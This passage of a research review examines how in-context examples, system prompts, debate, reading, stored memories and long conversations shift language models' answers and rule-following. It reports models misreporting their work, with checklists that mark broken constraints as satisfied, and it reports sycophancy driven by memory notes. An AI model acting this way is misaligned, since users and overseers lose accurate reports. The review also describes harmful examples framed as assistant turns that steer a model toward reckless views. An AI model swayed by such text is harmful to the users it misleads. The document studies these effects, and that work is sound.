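The curve can also fall instead of levelling off. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) tested four models of up to about eight billion parameters on tasks with a correct answer, and found that accuracy rose, peaked and then fell as examples accumulated. In two models built for very long inputs, it dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. Training on the same kind of data kept improving results where adding examples to the prompt no longer did. Too many examples in the context can evidently make a model perform worse, which neither Bayesian formula allows for.

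How examples are presented matters at least as much as how many there are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice and then asked it 64 questions, most of which had nothing to do with money. When the advice appeared as an assistant's answers, with the next answer left open, 31% of the replies were misaligned, meaning they endorsed harmful or reckless views. When the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents, fewer than 1% were. On the 35 questions furthest from finance and physical risk, the rates were 29% and 1%. Human raters who didn't know which format had preceded each reply found the same difference.

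Eight examples about money shifted answers about philosophy, wishes and creative writing, which shows that transient text can change behaviour well outside its own subject. In the formula's terms, the same words provided a good deal of evidence when presented as an assistant's behaviour, but almost none when presented as text to read.

The effect varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 11 points for financial advice, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none in a shorter test. Gemini's misalignment rate fell from about 40% with two to eight examples to 8% with 64, as the model began to refuse more often. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this comparison, so the decline could be due to the particular examples added or to the length of the prompt.

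### Is a system prompt a constant or more evidence?

In the formula, b is the model's leaning before it sees any examples, and it stays constant as examples accumulate. Developers hope a system prompt will have a similarly lasting effect. The experiments by Bigelow and colleagues don't show whether it does, because the constant shift they tested came from steering, which changes the network's internal state without adding text. A system prompt is text, which counts as evidence in their theory.

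A system prompt that stays the same in every run contributes the same evidence each time, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner could include it in b. The two ideas differ only if the prompt is discounted along with the examples, or if it changes how the model reads them. These possibilities would produce different curves. The table shows how much a system prompt that favours the persona would add to the log-odds, again with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.8.

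| Examples in the context | If the prompt is a constant shift | If it is worth 16 extra examples | If it raises γ from 0.8 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 128 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The placement experiments described earlier included no examples, so they can't show whether a system prompt shifts behaviour by a constant amount or acts like 16 examples. A decisive experiment would vary the number of examples from none to a hundred or more, with and without a fixed system prompt, and check whether the gap between the two curves stays constant on the log-odds scale. The closest studies each leave out part of this design.

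*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested models of at most 12 billion parameters on coin flips, for which the right answer is easy to calculate. The models had to continue a sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and all of them favoured heads. Adding a statement that the coin lands on heads a given percentage of the time had little effect on models without chat training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. The statement had more effect on chat-trained models, mostly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Listing actual flips worked better. Three flips improved the estimates significantly, although a hundred did not make them exact.

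So a plain statement of the coin's bias affected the model's predictions less than a handful of observed flips did. A few contrary examples may not outweigh a system prompt in the same way, because the statement was in ordinary prompt text, without the authority of the system role. Following it also required the model to turn a percentage into a matching probability, which small models do badly. The study mainly compares the statement with the flips, and doesn't test a fixed statement against a growing number of flips that contradict it.

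In a second experiment in the same paper, the coin favoured heads for 50 flips and tails for the next 50. The models' estimates adjusted to the change faster than those of an ideal observer who weighs all flips equally. Gupta and colleagues closely matched the models' estimates by multiplying the weight of all earlier flips by a fixed factor r at each new flip. As the sequence grows, the total weight approaches 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). The best-fitting r for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.88, so its estimates reflected the equivalent of about eight equally weighted flips. For the chat-trained version, r was 0.47, equivalent to about two flips. Chat training reduced the equivalent number of flips in most of the model pairs tested, but raised it in Mistral-7B from about three to eleven.

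In this account, the starting belief fades at the same rate as old flips. In the account by Bigelow and colleagues, the starting belief, b, is permanent and every example keeps its contribution. The two accounts therefore differ on whether anything a developer puts at the beginning of the context loses influence as examples accumulate. Part of the difference may come from the tasks. Giving more weight to recent flips helps when the coin changes halfway through, but a model has no reason to forget early answers when all hundred are in the voice of one persona. Forgetting of this kind could also help explain why one late safety example can have such a large effect.

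The best evidence on the system role itself comes from a further experiment by Liu and colleagues with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the user's text exactly the same, including eight harmful examples and a request to continue in the same way. Without a system message, between 40% and 56% of the replies were misaligned, but when a system message marked the examples as untrusted material, none of the 105 replies in each condition were. A drop from 53% to below 3.5%, the upper limit compatible with zero in 105, is a shift of at least 3.4 in log-odds.

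That is a large effect, but it was measured at only one number of examples. It could come from a constant shift of −3.4 or from the system message making each example count for almost nothing. The wording of the message favours the second explanation, since it tells the model how to treat the examples. Only repeating the experiment with different numbers of examples, such as 2, 8, 32 and 128, could show which is right, and in this set-up the effect of the examples themselves changes irregularly with their number.

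Liu and colleagues also tried describing a reckless persona in words, without examples. In the finance set, 69% of replies were then misaligned, compared with 41% for eight examples. The description had a stronger effect than the examples, the opposite of the result with coins. Gemini 3.1 Pro is far more capable than the models in the coin study, and people routinely ask chat models to adopt personas.

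Instructions and examples seem to work through partly different mechanisms inside the network, so an instruction may not act simply as more examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the two on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They identified the attention heads that contributed most to solving each task. Attention heads are small components that move information between positions in the text. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had only four in common in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in a smaller Llama model. Adding the signals from both sets to the network usually helped more than adding the signal from one. In some cases, though, adding one signal twice helped as much, so part of the benefit came from a stronger signal. The instructions were one-line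 task descriptions, not system prompts.

The most plausible interpretation is that "system prompt" covers texts that enter the formula in different places. A persona description probably shifts the starting point, while an instruction about how to treat later text probably changes the weight of each example. None of these experiments establishes this, but it can be tested. If it is right, a persona prompt should delay the crossover by a limited number of examples, while a prompt that tells the model to disregard examples should keep working as they accumulate.

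### A model's own replies as examples

Examples accumulate even when nobody writes any, because each new input includes the model's earlier replies. These replies appear in the assistant role, where Bigelow and colleagues also put their invented answers. In the forty-turn conversation described earlier, about 80% of the input at turn 40 consists of the assistant's 39 earlier replies, each an example of how it behaves.

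Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents copy themselves for this reason. They tested three models in eight environments, including mazes, web shopping and crafting games, and varied how much history each model could see.

| Model | Average score with full history | Last six rounds only | History cut to one round whenever it reaches twelve |
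|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

All three models did worst with the full history in context. Replacing the deleted rounds with a summary brought Qwen3-8B to 68.8, no better than deleting them, which suggests that most of the benefit came from removing the old replies. Wan and colleagues also found that as the history grew, attention to earlier replies rose and attention to the system prompt fell. That pattern fits self-imitation but doesn't prove it, because in the coin experiments a model's attention to a group of flips was almost unrelated to how well it used them.

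*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a similar loop, in which a model that sees its own past errors makes more of them. Telling the model to check its work didn't fully break the loop. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Sinha and colleagues found that past errors led to more errors regardless of the model's size, but that the effect disappeared when the model reasoned before each answer. Models that do this may therefore be much less prone to the loop than the small models in the table.

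If an assistant's replies do act as examples, early lapses can weaken a system prompt's effect, but replies that follow the prompt can also strengthen it. An assistant that follows its instructions for the first ten turns has ten examples of doing so in its context. No experiment described here directly tests whether such examples strengthen the prompt's effect.

Shortening the history removes good examples along with bad ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, performance improved as the visible history shrank, but the task no longer required anything from the older turns.

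## What debate, reading and stored memories do to a model's views

Much of what a model reads is neither an instruction to follow nor an example to copy, but it can still change the model's later answers while it stays in the context window. For example, a user might argue about the ethics of lying for six turns, or an agent might read a long political book to summarise it, without anyone asking the model to change its mind. Researchers often call the model's answers its beliefs, but their experiments measure only what a model says and does, so "view" here means an answer or a choice.

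### The same question before and after

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model a question, gave it an activity that filled its context window, and then repeated the question. (The first author is a different Geng from the one met earlier.)

Some activities were meant to change the model's position. In debates, two models from different families took opposite sides and tried to convince each other. In persuasion runs, one model tried for ten rounds to persuade another with a single technique, such as facts or an appeal to empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which are requests for help that a model might refuse. In other activities, which were not meant to persuade, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched the subject on the web, and answered 51 survey questions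 on matters such as gun control.

The researchers measured stated views by asking models to choose between two opposing statements, and actions by giving them tasks in which each choice of tool implied a stance. For instance, an assistant that picks a vegan restaurant acts as though it favours veganism. The table gives the percentage of stated views that changed, then the percentage of actions that did.

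| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
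| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

In debate, Claude Sonnet 4's stated views changed much less than GPT-5's, but the two models' actions changed about equally often. An evaluator who asked only for opinions would miss that similarity. Persuasion had a consistently larger effect than open debate only on GPT-5, whose stated views changed in 61% to 73% of cases across the five persuasion techniques. DeepSeek's stated views changed less under every technique than in debate. The figures for reading are smaller, but the reading experiments used different questions, so they don't show that books are weaker than arguments.

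Stated views changed in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the persuasion continued towards the tenth round. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes similar early changes in conversations between people and a model. Both sides changed their stances less and less, and from turn 21 their stances mostly stayed the same.

Longer reading generally changed more answers when the books were conservative, but with progressive books, answers tended to change early or not at all. The models gave progressive answers to most survey questions at the start, which left them more room to move in the conservative direction. The new material in longer reading may also matter more than its length. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026), which repeated the same text many times, the probabilities of the model's answers eventually settled.

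It is unclear what in the books changed the answers. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest to each survey topic, and the models still changed their answers. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information on the topic, but the evidence for this is weak. An 80,000-word text has around 4,000 sentences, so plenty of relevant material could remain, and each percentage in this test is based on only about 30 answers. In addition, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading just the 50 most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, the same share as after reading the full texts.

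### How much would have changed anyway

The main results include no runs in which a model simply answers the same question twice. Suppose a model picks its preferred statement with probability p, whatever it has read. Two independent answers then differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.85, that is 25.5%, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4's rate of change in debate. The formula can't exceed 50%, so this kind of random variation can't fully explain GPT-5's rates of 54.7% and 72.7%.

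Random variation also affects the researchers' second measure of stated views, a rating from 0 to 100 in which movement away from the model's original side counts as positive. GPT-5 moved 29 points on this scale after debate. But a model that answers 40 or 60 at random would score +10 on average without being persuaded, because its second answer would either match the first, scoring 0, or fall on the other side, scoring +20.

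A model can also change its answer just because it is asked again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice questions and selected those on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any other answer, the copies changed 37% of their answers. The rate rose to 47% when they saw the other copies' answers and 51% when they also saw the reasoning, so most of the change didn't require an outside argument.

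The 37% is high partly because the researchers selected disputed questions. On a full set of 198 science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Geng and colleagues also selected for disagreement, using safety queries that one model answered and the other refused. These borderline queries may produce unstable answers even without a debate.

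The baseline also varies greatly between models. Hao and colleagues found that, when reconsidering disputed questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. In *BeliefScope* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models made exactly the same choice on repeated runs about 98% of the time, but a Llama model did so only 49% of the time. The share of answers a model changes after debate is therefore hard to interpret unless the same model is also asked the same questions repeatedly without debate.

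### Neutral text changes behaviour too

Experiments need a neutral-text baseline as well as a repetition baseline, since any additional text might affect a model. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) included one in a study of whether persuasion on one subject changes how an agent carries out an unrelated task. Before the task, the agent received nothing, a neutral text of matched length, or a one-sentence argument against its stated view on a subject such as Mars colonisation. After either text, it had to commit to a stance. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model.

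| Text before the task | Time on web research | Websites visited | Time on coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 s | 2.5 | 21 s |
| Neutral | 61 s | 2.1 | 51 s |
| Persuasive | 96 s | 2.4 | 25 s |

Compared with no text, the neutral text shortened web research by about a quarter and more than doubled coding time. Jeong and colleagues report that persuasion increased the number of websites visited by 16% relative to the neutral text, but it made no clear difference relative to no text. Research took 56% longer after persuasion than after the neutral text, but only 15% longer than with no text.

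Adopting the new opinion seems to have made little difference. Agents persuaded by the argument spent 95 seconds on web research, and those not persuaded spent 98. The preceding conversation evidently affected the work, but the results don't show that a changed belief was the cause. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that adding even one neutral sentence to an agent's reasoning changed its preferred next action in 9.6% of cases.

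Jeong and colleagues also tested whether changed stances lasted through eight unrelated questions and answers. After an appeal to authority, the most effective technique for GPT-4.1 nano, 69% of the model's stances changed and stayed changed, compared with 52% when no persuasion technique was used. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 87% without a technique and between 66% and 81% with one, so persuasion made lasting changes less common. The trials without a technique may also have put some pressure on the models, if they included the same request to commit to a stance. Even so, looking only at the 69% would greatly overstate how much persuasion added.

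### Debate between newer models

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found much smaller changes in newer models. Groups of two or three models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 political and social questions. In 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, the chosen option was the same at the end as at the start.

The models' comments on each other's arguments were much less stable. Qian told them at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A one-off instruction about tone therefore greatly changed how much agreement the models expressed, even though the arguments had little effect on their chosen answers.

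The arguments did have some effect beyond that of extra text. In a separate test of two open-weight models, Qian compared another model's argument with neutral filler of the same length. Both models endorsed their own earlier reasoning less strongly after the argument than after the filler. Qwen3.8-27B typically moved from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" but kept its answer.

We can't conclude from Qian's study that newer models are harder to persuade, because it didn't directly replicate the earlier debates. Geng and colleagues assigned the models sides and used moral dilemmas and disputed safety queries, while Qian let the models form their own opinions on survey questions. Qian's models also saw everyone's initial answers at each turn, including their own, which may have encouraged them to stay consistent. A direct test would repeat the original questions and procedure on current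 models, with a repetition control.

### How a passing remark becomes persistent context

Geng and colleagues measured changes immediately after the activity but did not establish how long they lasted. The model's weights stay fixed, so a debate can affect a later conversation only if software adds some of the debate's text to that conversation.

Memory features usually rely on software that extracts information from past conversations, stores it, retrieves what seems relevant to a new request and inserts it into the context window, according to *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Many chat products use a simpler design that adds all the stored notes to the system context of each new conversation, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

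Suppose a memory feature turns the remark about the lost job, from the forty-turn conversation described earlier, into a ten-token note in the system prompt. The note then makes up nearly 2% of the input at the start of every later conversation, where the remark would not otherwise appear. It also gets the priority of the system role, although neither the user nor the developer wrote it as an instruction.

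The best-studied consequence is sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who averaged 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from an online forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile extracted from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

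| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it summarised, which ran to tens of thousands of tokens. However, only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Testing this would require giving the models the same profile without the instruction.

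The researchers also used unrelated, artificial conversations of the same length as a control. These raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama, so much of the effect of full histories on those models may have come from adding any long text. Political explanations, by contrast, moved closer to a student's views only when the model could accurately infer those views from the history. The experiment used a simple memory system because the researchers couldn't test commercial memory features directly.

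Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 sycophancy items and found far higher rates, with a median failure rate of 97.8%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 59%. The researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that provoked failures, so these figures don't estimate how often memory causes problems in ordinary use. They also counted an item as failed if even one of three answers was sycophantic. If each answer failed independently and at the same rate, a 97.8% failure rate would mean that about 72% of single answers were sycophantic, and 59% would mean about 26%.

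Their controls give stronger evidence that the notes themselves matter. Disabling memory substantially reduced sycophancy. In a separate test of whether notes on one subject intruded into answers about another, replacing the notes with ones from other items chosen at random cut failures by a factor of 2 to 12. The effect of memory also lasted within a conversation, as failure rates were similar whether the test question came at the start or after several unrelated turns.

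Stored memories can also lead to factual errors. Xiang and colleagues asked neutral questions, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space, after a user had mentioned a mistaken belief in an earlier conversation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of the factual questions correctly without memory and between 56% and 63% with seven different memory systems. The share of answers that followed the user's earlier remarks rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%. Supplying the whole earlier dialogue had a similar effect, so the problem doesn't depend on condensing it into notes.

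Correcting a memory may not remove its influence. When users had changed a preference, one system retrieved both the old and new versions in almost 99% of cases, but the small model Qwen3-8B gave the right answer only 24% of the time. Asking "Are you sure?" generally made performance worse. An instruction to use memories cautiously helped when the memories conflicted with evidence, but lowered performance by 13 to 21 points on tasks where personalisation was useful.

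Filtering memories before they reach the model involves the same trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. The strictest filter reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

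## Standing instructions over long conversations

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot to begin every response with the letter "o" and to stay under 200 words. The chatbot agrees, and its first answer, about unjust laws, begins with "ok". But the next answer, about sport, begins with "Sports", and the one after that, an advertisement for a paint set, begins with "Introducing", even though the user never withdrew the instruction.

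A failure late in a conversation doesn't prove that an instruction has worn off, because the rule may be hard to follow at any turn. Let C(t) be the share of replies at turn t that keep the rule. The decline is then

D(t) = C(1) − C(t)

If a model follows a rule in 60% of its replies at turn 1 and 58% at turn 50, its failures are mostly due to difficulty with the rule itself, not the length of the conversation. Several benchmarks now measure both initial compliance and how much it declines over a conversation. Their results range from no decline to the loss of most of a model's compliance.

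### Two chatbots and a probe question

In 2024 Li and colleagues had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. They wrote 100 system prompts, which set things like the chatbot's language, its character, the format of its answers or facts it had to remember. Each prompt came with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the probe question was what the chatbot does in London as a tourist, and the score was the probability, according to language-detection software, that the answer was in French. Some probes worked against the instruction, such as one that required a chatbot told to be joyful to describe its most disappointing experience.

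After each conversation, the researchers went back to every round, swapped the partner's message for the probe question and had the chatbot answer again. The probe never became part of the conversation, so a test at round 3 couldn't remind the chatbot of its instruction before round 4.

In 200 conversations with random pairs of system prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, although it had seen only the messages the partner wrote under that prompt. A joyful partner, for example, would have filled its context window with joyful text. This resembles the effect of accumulating examples, except that these examples arrived in the user's role. Li and colleagues also ran conversations in which the partner's system prompt was empty, and concluded that the partner's instruction had not caused the drift.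 They suspected the cause was the model's falling attention to its own system prompt.

GPT-3.5 drifted too, but both models are now several generations old. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Persistent Personas?* that having two models talk to each other mixes the effect of a long conversation with the models' influence on each other.

### Fifty turns with one rule or several

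In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem with a fixed list of questions. They took 1,446 rules from real conversations with chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "Speak in a Shakespearean style". They left out rules that models tend to follow without being told, and rules on which automatic judges often disagreed. They invented 200 users, each with 50 questions about the events of a day, and ran each user's questions under seven schedules of rules, for a total of 1,400 conversations. A reply succeeded only if it followed every rule in force at that turn.

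The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the 11 models lost between turn 1 and turn 50. In the last column, the conversation starts with one rule and gains a second at turn 11 and a third at turn 21.

| Model | One rule | Three rules from the start | One rule, replaced every ten turns | Rules added, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 40.5 |
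| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.0 | 44.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 40.0 | 54.5 | 19.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 |
| Average of all 11 | 26.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 65.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the best accuracy overall, although GLM-4.7-Flash lost less accuracy in three of the four columns. Size is a poor predictor of this loss across model families, since Qwen3-4B lost about a third as much as GPT-oss-120B with a single rule.

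Accuracy with added rules fell by an average of 63 points when a second schedule, with a new rule every five turns, is included. That figure overstates the effect of time, because the model had one rule to follow at turn 1 and three at turn 50. Conversations that had three rules from the start are a fairer comparison. Accuracy with added rules dropped below theirs as soon as the third rule arrived, at turn 11 or turn 21 depending on the schedule. The same number of rules is therefore harder to follow when they arrive one at a time. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models lose track of the earlier rules or fail to combine them with the new ones.

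Each time the user cancelled the old rule and gave a new one, average accuracy returned to about its level at turn 1. A model can evidently follow a recent instruction even when the transcript is long.

Accuracy fell faster under the new rules, though. On the ten-turn schedule, the last replacement came at turn 41. By turn 50, the tenth turn under the final rule, accuracy was 23 points below turn 1. With a single rule, it took all 50 turns to fall 26 points. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that replies written under cancelled rules remain in the context window as examples of other behaviour.

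Some models might have failed because the rule had left the context window, but that can't be the main cause of GPT-oss-120B's decline. When a conversation outgrew a model's window, the software dropped the oldest text, which included the rule. GPT-oss-120B's conversations with a single rule averaged 95,000 tokens, and some were much longer. But it lost even more accuracy when the rule changed every ten turns, which kept the current rule recent.

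The reported accuracies in this benchmark are too low because of errors by its judge. Canaverde and colleagues used GPT-oss-120B to check the replies. In a test on answers of known quality, it rejected 11.5% of those that kept their rule and accepted 0.7% of those that broke it. A model that never broke a rule would therefore score about 88% with one rule and, if the judge's errors were independent, about 69% (0.883³) with three. Errors at a constant rate can't produce a decline, but they slightly shrink a real one, so a loss of 10 points shows up as about 8.8.

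### Why shorter tests of newer models show little decline

Zhu and Yuan found almost no decline in seven newer models. Each conversation in their benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, begins with one rule and continues with questions on a related subject that never repeat the rule. Later questions make the rule somewhat harder to follow. For example, after demanding exactly three bullet points, the user asks for the pros and cons of each approach, which invites a longer answer. The researchers tested the models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, and counted a reply as a success only if it kept the rule and answered the question.

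| Model | Success at turn 3 | Turn 7 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 63% | 54% |
| Average | 90.9% | 90.7% | 90.0% |

Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average rises slightly, from 95.3% at turn 3 to 96.0% at turn 12. Gemini's result mainly reflects a low starting point. Each model gave only 25 answers at each turn, so Gemini's ten-point fall amounts to two or three answers.

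Gemini's poor score may also be partly due to how this benchmark works. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of 4 to 10 turns, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the rules that a program could check. Conversation length had no detectable effect in that range, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. The number of rules mattered far more. Most models passed about a third as often with three rules to satisfy as with one.

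These results don't contradict the large declines over 50 turns. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the strongest model in that experiment, lost 10.5 points between turn 1 and turn 50. At a steady rate, it would have lost about 2.4 points by turn 12, which is less than one answer in 25. A benchmark as small and short as StateTrack-Bench couldn't detect that loss.

Weaker models can get worse at following standing instructions quickly enough for a short test to show it. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on conversations in which users changed their rules partway through. The model followed 88.7% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65.3% of those in force at the eighth.

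Which model wrote the earlier replies may matter too. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written all the assistant's earlier replies, and the model under test wrote only the last one. That setup can't show the loop described earlier, in which a model's past errors lead to more. In the 50-turn conversations, each model continued from its own replies, including any that had already broken the rule.

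Zhu and Yuan also tested longer conversations, with mixed results. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4's compliance fell from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 100% to 95%. In a separate check with 12 scenarios, scored by a program, GPT-5.4 kept the rule 91.7% of the time at both points. The six models in that check, which left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, together kept the rule in 68 of 72 replies at turn 12, 69 at turn 30 and 65 at turn 50. A difference of three or four replies is weak evidence of decline. Newer models may well drift over 50 turns, but nobody has run a large enough experiment to measure by how much.

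### Which rules fail

The kind of rule affects compliance, though the evidence is patchy. Zhu and Yuan report that models did best with facts to remember, such as a user's preference, and worst with conditional rules, but their figures are inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 98.4% of tests overall, yet its scores in five equally sized categories average only 89%. The paper also gives two different averages for personas, 89.7% and 95.2%. Facts rank best and conditional rules worst in both sets of figures, but the figures support no more than that ordering.

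A model may remember a rule that requires counting and still break it. In the check with 12 scenarios, the models could restate every numerical rule at turn 50 but followed only 79% of them. All five failures involved counting something within the reply itself, such as its words. These errors have little to do with how long ago the user gave the rule.

Models seem more likely to exceed a resource limit than to break a prohibition. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave models research briefs with five to eight firm constraints and asked them to develop a proposal over six turns. The models violated 2.5% of the prohibitions and 19.8% of the resource limits. The user's later messages asked for more novelty, a stronger design or an additional component, which could plausibly push a plan over its budget without leading it to use a forbidden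 method.

### Stating a rule while breaking it

Zhu and Yuan describe a conversation in which every response has to end with its exact word count in brackets. When later asked about the weather, GPT-5.4-mini gives a reasonable answer with a suitable caveat but leaves out the count. In a copy of the conversation that ends just before that answer, the researchers instead ask the model which instructions are active, and it states the rule correctly.

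Asking the model to restate the rule in a copy of the conversation avoids reminding it of the rule in the original. The rate of recall without compliance is the share of tests in which the model restates the rule in the copy but breaks it in its reply in the original.

In the main experiment, 79 of 875 replies failed, and in 70 of those (88.6%) the model could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 43 of the 70. Excluding Gemini, the share was 27 of 32 (84.4%).

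The exact size of that share is uncertain for two reasons. First, a reply that kept the rule still counted as a failure if it answered the user's question badly. A smaller audit of 70 replies scored the two requirements separately, and 17 of its 30 failures had kept the rule. The same may be true of some of the 70 cases in the main experiment. Second, measured recall depends heavily on the set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro restated the rule in 43 of its 47 failures in the main experiment, but in none of ten conversations in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 restated it in one of ten audit conversations but followed it in six. In one of these conversations, Claude refused to state the rule while following it, so a failed recall test doesn't always mean that the model has lost the instruction.

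Kruthof's experiment provides a second measurement, with more runs and more pressure from the user. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the models, in a copy of the conversation, to restate the constraints, and they did so with 97.3% accuracy. But some pressured conversations ended with correct recall and a proposal that did not fully satisfy every constraint. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the results, the share of such conversations ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

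By Opus's scores, 91% of these cases were mild, stretching a constraint without plainly violating it. Human ratings are a better guide to the serious cases. Raters found an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single reply and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

The demands for improvement reduced adherence more than the number of turns did. In Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Kruthof followed turn by turn, the share of proposals that fell short rose from 42% at turn 1 to 79% at turn 2, after the first demand, and to 87% by turn 5. GPT-5.4's adherence barely changed. When the user wrote only "Continue", neither model showed a sudden drop. The failures under pressure are therefore closer to the conflicts between instructions discussed earlier than to gradual drift.

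The models also reported following constraints that they had broken. Kruthof's prompts asked for a checklist of the constraints at the end of each proposal. In 229 cases, a commercial model's checklist mentioned a constraint that its proposal had departed from. The checklist marked the constraint as satisfied in 223 of these cases and never flagged a departure. A user who relied on the checklist, or asked the model whether it remembered the rules, would have found nothing wrong.

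Recalling the constraints correctly was fairly easy, because they were still in the context window and the model only needed to copy them out. Even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the window.

Small models may fail earlier, at recalling the rules. *StateWise* tried a system prompt that told Llama-3.1-8B to list the rules in force before each answer. The lists were correct only 0.3% of the time. The model omitted rules, invented others from the subject of the conversation and never listed a rule as cancelled. It also complied less well with the prompt than without it. Recall without compliance may therefore be typical of models strong enough to keep track of their instructions.

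### Long conversations under a true system prompt

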